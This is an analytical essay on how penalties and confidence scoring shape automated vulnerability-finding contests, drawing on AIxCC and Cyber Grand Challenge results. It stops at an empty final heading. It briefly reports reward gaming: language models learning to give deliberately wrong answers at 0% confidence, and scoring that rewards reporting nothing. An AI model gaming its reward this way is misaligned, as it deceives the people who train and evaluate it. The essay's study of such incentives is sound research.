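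Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches submitted without proofs. If all three scored, they earned at most 18 points, roughly what Theori lost on all its errors. But we don't know how many of Theori's 43 wrong patches also lacked proofs, so we can't tell whether submitting patches without proofs gained it more points than it lost.

It is also uncertain whether the three patches scored. Carney reports that the finalists patched 11 unplanted flaws in Java projects, three of them without a proof, but doesn't name the team responsible for those three. If these were Theori's three patches, and no rival had proved the flaws, DARPA would have had no crashing input to test them with. Under its rules, a patch that fixes no known flaw counts as wrong.

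Three systems patched shadowsocks-libev overflows they had never triggered. Two of them did so by accident. They wrote patches only after finding a proof, but their patch for one overflow also fixed others.

Team Atlanta's system could write patches without proofs, but the team chose not to use those patches. It explains that running several patch-writing programs helps only if there is a way to judge their results, and a crashing input provides one. The team says it debated the choice extensively and checked it on an internal benchmark. Trail of Bits and Shellphish also held back unproved patches.

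A first error barely lowers an accurate system's score, so a few such patches would have made almost no difference to Team Atlanta's. The multiplier can't have decided first place. If Team Atlanta had lost the same percentage as Theori, it would have lost about 28 points and still won by 145. Team Atlanta nevertheless calls its conservative strategy decisive, citing its accuracy and its bundle scores.

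According to Trail of Bits' account of the teams' strategies, its system also tested proofs against patches and strategically submitted proofs that might break other teams' patches. So at least one finalist planned to use rivals' weak patches against them, which the rules made possible. It is unknown how many patches this defeated, if any.

### The price of waiting

Under DARPA's time multiplier, a proof or patch submitted halfway through the challenge window loses a quarter of its value, and one submitted at the deadline loses half. The value of a bundle of the two falls accordingly. The clock for an alert starts when the organisers send it (AIxCC, 2025), so a system can still earn the full point on an alert sent late in the window.

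Because of the multiplier, teams' restrictions on unproved patches lowered the points those patches could earn. Fuzzing Brain waited until halfway, which reduced the value of such a patch from 6 points to 4.5. An unproved patch from Lacrosse would have earned little more than 3. Theori's 45-minute wait would reduce the value by only 3% in a 12-hour window, to 5.8 points.

Any test that takes time similarly delays the points for a good patch, but it avoids an error if the patch is bad. Suppose a system has a patch with a 50% chance of working and a test that would show whether it does. If the system already has 4 accurate submissions worth 16 points and no errors, an error would lose it only 0.03 points, so the test is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1% of the window, or about six minutes out of 12 hours. If the system already has four errors, the next would lose it 0.52 points, and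 the test would be worthwhile even if it took about two hours. The two multipliers therefore favour submitting quickly when a system has no errors and testing for longer when it has several.

We can estimate how many points each team lost to delay by comparing its score on Carney's scoreboard with the full value of the correct proofs and patches that Zhang and colleagues counted for it.

| Team | Average share of window used, proofs | Average share of window used, patches | Points lost to delay | Points lost to errors |
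|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 15% | 16% | 21.2 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 13% | 22% | 16.3 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 29% | 16% | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 4% | 15% | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 29% | 35% | 19.8 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 28% | 42% | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 32% | 19% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Five of the seven teams lost more points to delay than to errors. The delay figures exclude bundles, so the total loss from delay was higher. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because a system needs time to find a flaw before it can prove or patch it.

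On average, Theori's patches arrived earlier in the window than its proofs. This fits its practice of writing patches without waiting for a proof, although the two averages cover different sets of flaws. Duplicates also make proofs look slower, because only the last working proof of a flaw scores. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw, but it lost at most 0.32 points to the delay, since the proof that scored still earned 1.68 out of 2.

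Shellphish was the most cautious about patches. Besides its five-minute search for new crashes, it waited at least an hour before choosing which patches to send. It lost 18% of the value of its patches to delay and almost nothing to errors. We can't tell how much of that delay came from checking patches rather than from finding the flaws late.

### Why the overall accuracy figure misleads

Carney's scoreboard lists Theori's accuracy over the whole final as 44.4%. Team Atlanta puts this into DARPA's formula and gets a multiplier of 0.904, which would mean a loss of almost 10%. Theori actually lost 7.2%, because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so the loss depended on how the errors were spread across challenges.

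Suppose a system makes 4 accurate submissions on each of ten challenges and scores 16 points per challenge, for a total of 160. It also makes 50 wrong submissions, so its overall accuracy is 40 out of 90, or 44.4%.

| Where the 50 errors fall | Points lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on each of the ten challenges | 15.2 | 9.5% |
| 25 on each of two challenges | 17.7 | 11.0% |
| All on one challenge | 11.8 | 7.4% |
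| All on an eleventh challenge, where it has no points | 0 | 0% |

A system that makes many errors on one challenge can't lose more than the points it has there. But if its errors fall on a few challenges where it has points, it can lose more than its overall accuracy suggests. Fuzzing Brain's overall accuracy of 53.8% would imply a loss of 4.6%, but it lost 8.1%. Team Atlanta's 91.3% would imply a loss of 0.02 points, but it lost 0.4.

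The sources also disagree about the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that about 76 of Theori's 144 counted submissions were correct, or 53%. With the same 76 correct submissions, Carney's figure of 44.4% would require a total of 171. For Fuzzing Brain, Carney's percentage implies about ten fewer errors than Zhang and colleagues' figures do. Zhang and colleagues leave out duplicates, which may explain some of the gap, but not why Carney's total is lower for Fuzzing Brain.

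We can check the penalty only for Lacrosse, because its few submissions seem to have been for a single challenge. Carney's figure of 42.9% fits 3 correct submissions out of 7, which gives a loss of 10.7%, the same as Zhang and colleagues report. But Zhang and colleagues' counts give 3 out of 5, which would mean a loss of 2.6%. The points lost are therefore more reliable than the counts of wrong submissions, and the estimate of a quarter of a point per error is approximate.

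### Did the multiplier decide second place?

After the awards, Trail of Bits (2025) said it believed accuracy had been a determining factor in its second place, though DARPA had not yet released the data. The scores support this in one sense, because Theori would have finished second with the same submissions and no multiplier. Theori would also have finished second if it had lost less than 7.6 points to the multiplier instead of 16.3.

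But the gap was 8.7 points, so several other things could have decided the order. Before the multiplier, Trail of Bits earned 11.7 more points than Theori from bundles. One more working patch from Theori, with a proof it already had and a correct bundle, would have added about 9 points at its average values, making second place very close. Two such patches would have more than made up for all its errors.

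Theori had plenty of time to find those patches. The final ran in seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third and Theori's after the fourth. They think a Wireshark challenge in the third phase, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, most likely triggered this. This is a hypothesis because the organisers had only the operating data that the teams chose to send. If both systems had kept working, either could have finished ahead.

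System failures also explain more of the rest of the ranking than accuracy penalties do. Team Atlanta's system stayed active throughout and finished 173 points ahead of Trail of Bits, a margin more than ten times the largest accuracy penalty. But Team Atlanta scored nothing on the Apache POI challenges, where its system failed without raising an alarm. Lacrosse came last after its scheduling machine ran out of memory.

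We can't tell how much unproved patches contributed to Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's errors. The three teams that allowed them got 35 of 126 patches right (28%), while the other four teams got 64 of 76 right (84%). But those four were also the only teams that cut their patches down to the smallest set that worked, so sending unproved patches, failing to remove redundant ones, or both could explain the gap.

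Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They trace most of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's wrong patches to bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. If so, many of the errors came from a design fault rather than a decision to gamble. Unproved patches also can't explain Theori's 21 wrong proofs. With a heavier penalty, the teams might have tested for such faults beforehand, but nobody could stop a burst once the final had started.

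It is harder to establish whether the multiplier made the teams more careful. Trail of Bits reports that Team Atlanta turned off unproved patches to avoid accuracy penalties, and Zhang and colleagues say the three teams that allowed them added delays for the same reason. These accounts show that the rule influenced the teams' designs. But DARPA didn't run the same systems without the multiplier, and recalculating the final scores without it can't show what the teams would have built. If there had been no multiplier, Team Atlanta might have sent unproved patches, and Theori might have sent more of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teams' techniques separately under equal conditions, which they say would have cost too much.

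The rule may also have caused problems that don't appear in the scores. lkmidas says that 42-b3yond-6ug learned the final rules on duplicates and accuracy around the last practice round, so it added two components to filter out duplicate patches. The system tested each patch against the crashes from other suspected flaws, and if two patches each stopped the crashes the other was meant to fix, it submitted only one. The team finished these components very close to the deadline, which lkmidas calls "a nightmare for testing".

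In the final, 42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta, but got just 3 working patches accepted, compared with Team Atlanta's 31. By the team's analysis, it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in submission. Neither lkmidas nor Zhang and colleagues connect the bug to the late components. If the two were connected, the team lost far more points by preparing for the penalty than the 0.3 it lost to the multiplier.

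## Genuine findings that a penalty keeps back

A scoreboard shows what each system submitted, but not the real flaws it found and withheld. To illustrate this loss, suppose a system has 470 findings, each worth one point if real, and has correctly estimated the chance that each is real.

| Group | Findings | Chance of being real | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
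| Plausible | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| Weak | 400 | 2% | 8 | 392 |

If the system sends everything, the organiser receives 41 real findings and 429 false ones. The next table gives the system's average score under several rules, and the last two columns show its best choice. The scores are based on the assumption that all the findings belong to one challenge and, for F1, that the program has 50 flaws.

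| Rule | Send all | Strong and plausible | Strong only | Best choice | Real findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 41 | 33 | 18 | All | 0 |
| AIxCC multiplier | 12.5 | 30.4 | 18.0 | Strong and plausible | 8 |
| Fine of 0.1 | −1.9 | 29.3 | 17.8 | Strong and plausible | 8 |
| Fee of 0.1 on every submission | −6 | 26 | 16 | Strong and plausible | 8 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.51 | Strong and plausible | 8 |
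| Minimum precision of 50% | 0 | 0 | 18 | Strong only | 23 |
| Fine of 1 | −388 | −4 | 16 | Strong only | 23 |
| Fine of 16, as in SV-COMP | −6,823 | −559 | −14 | Nothing | 41 |

Under each of the four milder penalties, the organiser gives up 8 real findings and avoids 392 false ones, or 49 false reports for each real flaw lost. With a fine of 1, the organiser gives up another 15 real findings to avoid only 35 more false ones, or 2.3 for each. The system then withholds 56% of the real flaws it has found.

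Quotas and reputation thresholds can fall between these choices. With a quota of 20, the system would send only the strong group. If at least 20% of its submissions had to be valid, it could send the strong and plausible groups plus about 105 weak findings, of which two would be real.

### The best fine

Whether those trades are worthwhile depends on what a false report costs. Let *V* be the value of a real finding to the organiser, after the cost of checking it, and let *K* be the cost of checking a false one. Receiving a finding with probability *p* of being real benefits the organiser, on average, if

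$$pV-(1-p)K>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{K}{V+K}$$

The system submits when *p* exceeds *f*/(*v* + *f*), the break-even probability for a reward *v* and a fine *f*. The two thresholds are equal when

$$\frac{f}{v}=\frac{K}{V}$$

If checking a false report costs a tenth of what a real finding is worth, the best fine is a tenth of the reward. A well-calibrated system then submits exactly the findings the organiser wants.

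In the example, an organiser with *K* = 0.1*V* gets a net benefit of 29.3*V* from the strong and plausible groups together. A fine of 1 reduces this to 17.8*V*, because the plausible group is not submitted. With no fine, the net benefit falls to −1.9*V*, because the weak group is submitted too and 392 of its 400 reports are false. But if *K* is only 0.01*V*, having no fine gives the best result, 36.7*V*, and a fine of 1 roughly halves it.

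The organiser doesn't need to know *K* exactly, because any fine between 0.02 and 0.43 leads the system to send the strong and plausible groups. Real findings don't fall into three distinct groups, so an actual contest would have less room for error, but a fine that is wrong by a factor of two will often do little harm.

### Machine checking and human checking

*K* is tiny when a server can check a finding by running an input. If a test costs 5 cents and a real flaw is worth $1,000, the best penalty is 0.005% of the reward, and the system should submit even the weak group.

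Human checking costs far more. Zhang and colleagues' patching experiment used a person-week of expert review, or about 45 minutes per patch, which comes to about $38 at $50 an hour. The best fine would then be about 4% of the reward for a patch worth $1,000, which would stop the weak findings but not the plausible ones, and about 75% for a patch worth $50, which would stop both.

The AIxCC multiplier lowers a system's score by at most about 14% of the value of an average correct submission for each error. This is reasonable if a maintainer's *K* is a small fraction of *V*, but too lenient for minor flaws that take an hour to check.

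Organisers haven't always based their penalties on such costs. In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, Iannacone and Bridges (2019) describe the 1999 KDD Cup, a network intrusion detection contest that weighted mistakes by factors of 1 to 4. They conclude that the weights apparently compensated for the uneven sizes of the attack categories, since neither the task description nor the evaluation discussed the cost of a false alarm. Their own method measures everything in dollars, though they say accurate inputs are hard to find.

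### Severe, rare and hard-to-prove flaws

A single fine sets the same threshold for every finding, but the value of a genuine finding, *V*, can vary widely. Suppose a minor flaw is worth 1 to the maintainers, a severe one is worth 20, and a false report of either costs 1 to check. The best threshold is 50% for the minor flaw and 4.8% for the severe one. If the organiser awards 1 point for each genuine flaw and deducts 1 for each false report, the system withholds a severe flaw that has a 30% chance of being real, even though reporting it would be worth 5.3 on average.

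The AIxCC rules awarded the same points for a proof of any vulnerability, however severe. An organiser could instead award 20 points for a severe flaw and keep the penalty at 1, if the checker can identify severe flaws.

Rare flaws fall below the threshold for reporting because they remain improbable even when the evidence for them is strong. Suppose a warning sign is 50 times as likely to appear in flawed code as in sound code. If one place in 50 contains the flaw, the sign raises the probability of a flaw to 51%. If only one place in 1,000 contains it, the same sign raises the probability to 4.8%. When the fine for a false positive equals the reward for a genuine finding, reporting pays on average only above 50%, so a competitor would withhold the rarer flaw even when it is real.

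Suppose the organiser would have to read about 20 false reports of a rare kind of flaw for each real one. A penalty that stops those reports is reasonable if the rare flaw is worth the same as a common one, but it is a mistake if the rare flaw is worth much more, perhaps because nobody else looks for it. Systems will also tend to misjudge how likely these reports are to be correct, because their developers have few past examples to compare them with.

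A penalty can keep back flaws that are hard to prove, even when the system is almost sure they are real. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of being real and, if it is, the system's input has a 40% chance of triggering it. The submission then has only a 36% chance of passing, so a penalty equal to the reward would keep it back. The FreeRDP overflow that Theori's system rarely managed to trigger was a flaw of this kind, and Team Atlanta's decision to hold back patches without proofs affects similar flaws.

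### Unanswered alerts in the AIxCC final

The organisers knew which eight of the 13 SARIF alerts were valid, so teams' responses to them show how much a cautious policy can leave out. Zhang and colleagues give each team's policy and results.

| Team | When it gave a verdict | Verdicts | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Always; a language model decided, with proofs as a fallback | 13 | 10 | 9.7 |
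| Shellphish | Always; a language model decided | 12 or 13 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Fuzzing Brain | If a proof matched or a language model judged the alert valid | 7 or 8 | 7 | 6.2 |
| Team Atlanta | If a proof matched | 8 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Theori | Always; it compared alerts with its suspected flaws | 7 or 8 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Trail of Bits | If a proof matched | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Lacrosse | Always; a language model decided | 0 | 0 | 0 |

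The counts and percentages that Zhang and colleagues report differ by one verdict for three of the teams.

A system that answers only when it has a matching proof can never mark an alert incorrect, so it gives up the points for all five invalid alerts and for any valid alert it can't prove.

The AIxCC rules gave teams little reason to hold back an uncertain verdict, because the accuracy multiplier was the only penalty for a wrong one. For a system with four accurate submissions worth 16 points and no errors, an immediate verdict with a 50% chance of being right adds 0.49 points on average. If the system already has four errors, the verdict still adds 0.41. In the final, 42-b3yond-6ug lost only 0.3 points from all its errors, including three wrong verdicts.

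Even a one-point penalty wouldn't have made it better for a well-calibrated system to withhold its findings. With that penalty, 42-b3yond-6ug would still have led the category with 6.7 points, ahead of Fuzzing Brain with at most 6.2.

Requiring a proof didn't make Team Atlanta's verdicts noticeably more accurate, either. Its system wrongly matched proofs to two invalid alerts, so 75% of its verdicts were right, compared with 77% for 42-b3yond-6ug. That difference isn't meaningful with so few alerts. 42-b3yond-6ug's result also isn't strong evidence of good judgement, since a program that called every alert valid would have got 8 right.

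System failures probably explain many of the alerts that Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse left unanswered. Team Atlanta's system kept running, so its five unanswered alerts are the best evidence of caution. Three of them were invalid and two were valid. If it had called all five incorrect at the deadline, it would have gained about 1.5 points, which is trivial compared with its total of 393.

The loss would matter more to a maintainer, because someone still has to read an existing alert when the system gives no verdict on it. Staying silent saves the maintainer time only when the finding is new.

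### Scoring well by doing nothing

In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, an earlier contest between automated systems, seven entrants defended identical copies of a changing set of flawed network programs and attacked one another's copies. Shellphish, whose system was Mechanical Phish, later calculated that an entry that connected and did nothing would have finished third.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organisers scored each service in each of the 96 rounds. With the scale used in the final, the formula was

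$$\text{score}=100\times\text{availability}\times\text{security}\times\text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the service lost functions or slowed down. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of rivals that the system successfully attacked. A system that did nothing therefore earned 200 of a possible 400 points for a service if no rival broke into it, and 100 if one did.

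Replacing a service with a patched version set its availability to zero for a round. This penalised every submission, whether or not the patch was good. Patching a service that nobody was attacking lost 200 points at once and then saved 100 in each later round in which the patch stopped an attack, so it took two such rounds to recover the loss. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services.

There are two independent versions of the do-nothing calculation. Shellphish published one in Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), and *The Only Winning Move* (2016) based the other on the data DARPA released.

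| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem, first | 270,042 |
| Xandra, second | 262,036 |
| Doing nothing, according to *The Only Winning Move* | 258,500 |
| Doing nothing, according to Shellphish | 255,678 |
| Mechanical Phish, third | 254,452 |

After extra checks, DARPA (2016) confirmed Mechanical Phish's third place, which came with a $750,000 prize. Shellphish's estimate for doing nothing is lower because it assumes that once a service was broken into, attacks on it succeeded in every later round.

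Both estimates may be too high. A rival's attack might have failed against every patched service but succeeded against an entry with no patches, and the data wouldn't show it. In Shellphish's version, 13 more successful attacks, out of 1,422 combinations of service and round, would have put the idle entry behind Mechanical Phish. In the other version, 41 would have. Shellphish doubts that patches hid many attacks, since Mayhem's team had patched only 10 programs. The idle entry's exact placing is uncertain, but it would clearly have been competitive, with 45% of the maximum score compared with the winner's 47%.

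Shellphish lost many of its points by patching too readily. It patched 78 of the 82 services, then had to withdraw 10 patches that broke the program and 7 that slowed it too much. The team had dropped its checks for these problems because fewer than 2% of its patches had failed in either way in earlier tests, but 22% did in the final. The team calculated that its system, Mechanical Phish, would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each service only after attacking it.

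Patching could still gain points despite the availability penalty. The penalty did so much damage because patches were unreliable. The data in *The Only Winning Move* imply that patching all 82 services once would have lost 16,400 points in availability, while perfect patches, in place before every attack, would have saved 25,900. An entry that did only this perfect patching would have scored 268,000, enough for second place.

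According to Price and colleagues, interviews after the event suggested that the penalty led some teams to delay replacing services and to avoid replacing any service twice. Most teams also avoided network filters, which could have blocked attacks. Some weren't confident they could predict how much a filter would slow their services, and feared a heavy penalty. The organisers had expected teams to use filters heavily. They later concluded that they should have stated clearly what they were measuring, instead of letting teams infer it from test scores.

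Launching an attack, by contrast, carried no penalty, and a system could try up to 10 times per round against each rival's copy of a service. A few teams launched generic attacks whenever they had nothing better. One such attack guessed four bytes of secret data at random and was once right. The contest therefore encouraged careless attacks while discouraging defences that might have worked.

In the qualifying round, DARPA had avoided rewarding inactivity by giving a replacement program zero unless it stopped at least one of the organisers' own attacks, so handing back the original program earned nothing. The organisers dropped those attacks from the final because they expected systems to keep changing their programs. Price and colleagues now advise organisers to test scoring rules against an imaginary team that does nothing. AIxCC does not have this problem because an idle system scores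 zero.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues that nobody should judge DARPA or the contest by this result, since it was hard to foresee and depended on the scores the teams happened to get. *The Only Winning Move* also defends the design, and blames the difficulty of the task and the incompleteness of the systems. These points are fair about the placing, but the formula set both the guaranteed 100 or 200 points per service and the zero for replacing one.

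A heavy penalty could have a similar effect on a program that learns from its own score. If only 10% of its early reports are real and the penalty equals the reward, *v*, each report loses 0.8*v* on average, so training would favour reporting nothing. Once the program stopped reporting, it would get no feedback on which reports were right and might never learn to tell real findings from false ones. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as the program improved would reduce this risk.

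Human teams can at least study the rules. *Do You Feel Lucky?* analyses a live security exercise that made teams choose between risk and reward. The teams considered the risks, and those that understood them were able to improve their standing.

### The case for strict penalties

The calculation of the best fine assumes that someone reads every report. Maintainers often can't, and a false report may then take up time they would have spent reading a real one. The table gives the number of real flaws a maintainer would find in the three-group example if she read the reports in random order.

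| Reports she can read | System sends all | Strong and plausible | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 18 |
| 70 | 6.1 | 33 | 18 |
| 470 | 41 | 33 | 18 |

If she has time to read only 20 reports, the fine of 1 that withheld over half the real findings gives her the largest number of real flaws. The 23 withheld findings would have taken up time she needed for better ones. Her position is close to that of a volunteer project such as curl, which was reading about 20 reports for each real flaw before it ended its bounty. If the reports came with reliable confidence ratings, she could read the strongest first, and the weak ones would do much less harm.

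Too many false reports can also make people distrust the real ones. Iannacone and Bridges describe a 1998 DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors that measured false alarms per day, to emphasise the time analysts spend on them. Its designers warned that hundreds a day "make a system almost unusable, even with high detection accuracy", because analysts can no longer believe the alerts. In the formula, *K* rises with the number of false reports, so a penalty based on the time it takes to read one will be too low.

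Defenders of strict penalties can also say that a withheld finding needn't be lost, because the system can test it further. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being real, a real finding earns 1 point, and a test would settle whether it is real. With no penalty, the system would submit the finding anyway, so the test adds nothing to its expected score. With a penalty of 0.1, the test adds 0.07 points by preventing false reports. With a penalty of 1, the system would otherwise withhold the finding, and the test adds 0.3 points because the system can submit the finding if it proves real.

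The incentive to test has a limit. For findings with a 30% chance of being real, the value of the test stops rising once the fine reaches 0.43, the point at which the system would withhold them without a test. A higher fine encourages more testing only of findings that are more likely to be real. If no available test can confirm a flaw, such as one that depends on rare timing, a strict fine keeps it back however much checking the system is willing to do.

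## Stated confidence, and prizes awarded by rank

A system penalised for false positives can either submit a finding or withhold it. An organiser can add a third option by asking for the probability that each finding is real and scoring that probability too. The system can then submit a finding to which it assigns a 30% probability, report that figure, and let the maintainer decide whether to read the finding.

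### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a system gets its highest expected score by stating the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a system states confidence *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the finding is real and *q*² when it is false. If the true chance is *p*, the average penalty is

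$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The system can change only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. For a finding that has a 30% chance of being correct, the system loses 0.21 on average if it states 30%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.57 if it states 90%.

If a contest only penalised each claim by the squared error of its stated confidence, a system could get the best possible score by reporting nothing. The organiser therefore needs a rule for unreported flaws. One option is to treat each of them as a claim stated at 0%, which loses 1 point if the flaw is real. Compared with silence, a claim stated with confidence *q* then gains 1 − (1 − *q*)² points if it is real and loses *q*² if it is false. The organiser can award those amounts directly. This leaves out the deduction for silence, but that deduction would be the same for every team, so the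 ranking doesn't change and nobody has to know how many flaws exist.

| Stated confidence | Points if real | Points if false | Average if the confidence is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | −0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

The last column is *p*², so an honest claim never lowers the expected score. The overconfident model described earlier, which gave 160 flags a 50% chance when only 8 were real, would score −32. Stating 5% for the same flags would raise its score to 0.4, and the organiser would still receive all 8 real findings, which the model withheld under a fixed fine once its estimate was corrected.

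The rule is closely related to fixed fines and confidence targets. Suppose the system states its confidence in a finding and the organiser then draws a target *t* at random. If the stated confidence is above *t*, the finding counts as submitted, and it earns 1 point if correct or loses *t*/(1 − *t*) if wrong. Otherwise it scores zero. A system that overstates its confidence will sometimes submit at targets where it expects to lose points, and one that understates it will miss targets where it expects to gain them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that when scores are averaged over targets in this way, a system does best by stating its true confidence. If the chance of drawing a target *t* is proportional to 1 − *t*, the average is exactly the score in the table.

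### Letting the maintainer choose the cut-off

The best threshold depends on how much a false report harms a maintainer, and with stated probabilities each maintainer can apply her own threshold to the same list. In the three-group example, a maintainer who loses a hundredth of a real finding's value on each false report would set a threshold of 1% and read all 470 findings. If she loses a tenth, she would set it at 9% and read the 70 strong and plausible ones. If she loses the full value, she would set it at 50% and read only the 20 strong ones.

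An organiser who uses a fine has to pick one of these cut-offs for everybody, and systems don't report the findings that fall below it. If systems state probabilities instead, they can report those findings too. A maintainer can then go back to them when she has time, or use a lower cut-off for flaws that would be severe if real.

Some evidence suggests that discarded findings are worth keeping. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a static-analysis tool and rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that both a language-model filter and human reviewers had overlooked. They point out that one crashing run confirms a bug, whereas dismissing a warning amounts to claiming that no run could trigger it.

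Some scanners already attach confidence scores to their findings but use their own fixed cut-offs. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for software built around AI agents that sorts findings into four tiers, divided at 0.92, 0.60 and 0.30, and suppresses everything below 0.30. If its scores were true probabilities, it would suppress a severe flaw that had a 25% chance of being real, even though the best threshold for reporting the severe flaw in the earlier example was 4.8%.

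### Padding and checking

Because an honest claim never loses points on average, a system has no reason to leave anything out. The 400 weak findings would add only 0.16 points, less than a single strong one. But a program that generated 10,000 claims with a 2% chance each would gain 4 points, as much as five strong findings, and send the maintainer 9,800 false ones. She could filter them out with a confidence cut-off, but the organiser would still have to score them.

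A small charge on each claim would stop this. With a charge of *k*, a claim is worth making only if *p*² exceeds *k*, so a charge of 0.01 sets the threshold at 10%. The strong and plausible groups together would earn 20 points instead of 20.7. The 8 real flaws in the weak group would go unreported, as they did under the mildest fines.

Checking the findings is the larger task, because nobody can score a probability until someone knows whether the claim was true. Experts reviewing patches for Zhang and colleagues took 45 minutes per patch. At that rate, checking the 470 findings would take about 350 hours.

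Checking and scoring only the findings above a confidence cut-off would save time, but it would reward exaggeration. With a cut-off of 30%, a system that honestly stated 20% would earn nothing, but if it stated 30% it would earn 0.03 points on average. A better way to save time is to check a random tenth of all claims and multiply their scores by ten. This cuts the work to about 35 hours and leaves expected scores unchanged, so honesty still gives the best average score. However, luck then has more influence on the result.

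The organiser also has to say what the probability refers to. For the hard-to-trigger flaw in the previous section, the right probability was 90% for "this is real" but only 36% for "this input will pass your check". If the organiser asks how likely the flaw is to be real but scores the answer with a crash test, a system that correctly reports 90% will look overconfident.

### Can models supply the probabilities?

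Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, as it does in tests, and the models tend to become overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Brier penalty from this reward, so answers earn the same points as in the table above. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and another on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, sometimes with the necessary paragraphs removed.

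The table compares the two rewards. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with Brier penalty | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
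| Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The training made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But none of the tests involved software security, and a competition's code will usually be unfamiliar, so the error of 0.21 is a better guide to what to expect in a contest than the error of 0.03. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still assign high confidence to contradictory answers.

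The formula has to keep the reward for being right. If a developer trains a model on the Brier penalty alone, the model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to do this on some questions when the training reward allows it. Doubling the Brier penalty also causes this problem, because an honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right then scores worse on average than a deliberate error. In a contest, the same doubling would make a system withhold every finding below 50%. *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent training method, keeps the penalty at its original size.

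Models seem to be better at stating confidence than at acting on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence correctly stayed almost the same, but that they failed to abstain when that confidence was too low to justify answering. This supports asking the model only for a probability and applying the cut-off separately.

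The stated number may still reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes. Damani and colleagues noticed something similar when they measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer. The model had usually settled on the answer while reasoning, so the probability was inflated by the time it wrote the answer down.

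A team can correct such scores if it has enough labelled examples. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate classifier on past answers labelled right or wrong. This consistently improved on the raw scores, though the best type of classifier depended on the task.

There is less evidence from security work. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measured how well three models' confidence matched the security of code they had written. Their confidence was less reliable in realistic, repository-sized settings than on self-contained tasks, which is discouraging for contests built on real projects. However, judging one's own code is a different task from judging a suspected flaw in someone else's, and two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old.

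Amazon Web Services has tested stated probabilities on a related task. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules for recognising web requests that exploit known vulnerabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates the probability that a rule will miss malicious requests and the probability that it detects something merely correlated with the flaw. On 100 rules, the calibration error was 0.17, and a good rule outscored a bad one about 75% of the time.

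When Garg and colleagues used these scores to reject weak rules for 50 vulnerabilities, false positives fell by 67% and the number of good rules stayed the same. We can't credit the probabilities with the whole improvement, because the system also passed the model's reasons back to the rule writer, which could then fix the rule.

A system that only needs to rank its findings can use less accurate estimates. One of the tools that reported suspected flaws to Theori's system was wrong about 99.9% of the time, so the system had to filter heavily. Theori asked a language model to call each report "likely" or "unlikely" and used the probability the model gave to each word rather than its answer. It repeated this several times to get a score between 0 and 1.

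Scoring a report this way cost about $0.001, and only the top 20% went on to a detailed investigation, which cost $0.50 per report. For 10,000 reports, that comes to about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all. We don't know how many real flaws were in the other 80%. Zhang and colleagues report that Shellphish and Lacrosse instead ranked their candidates by a weighted vote among several tools and models.

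### When only rank pays

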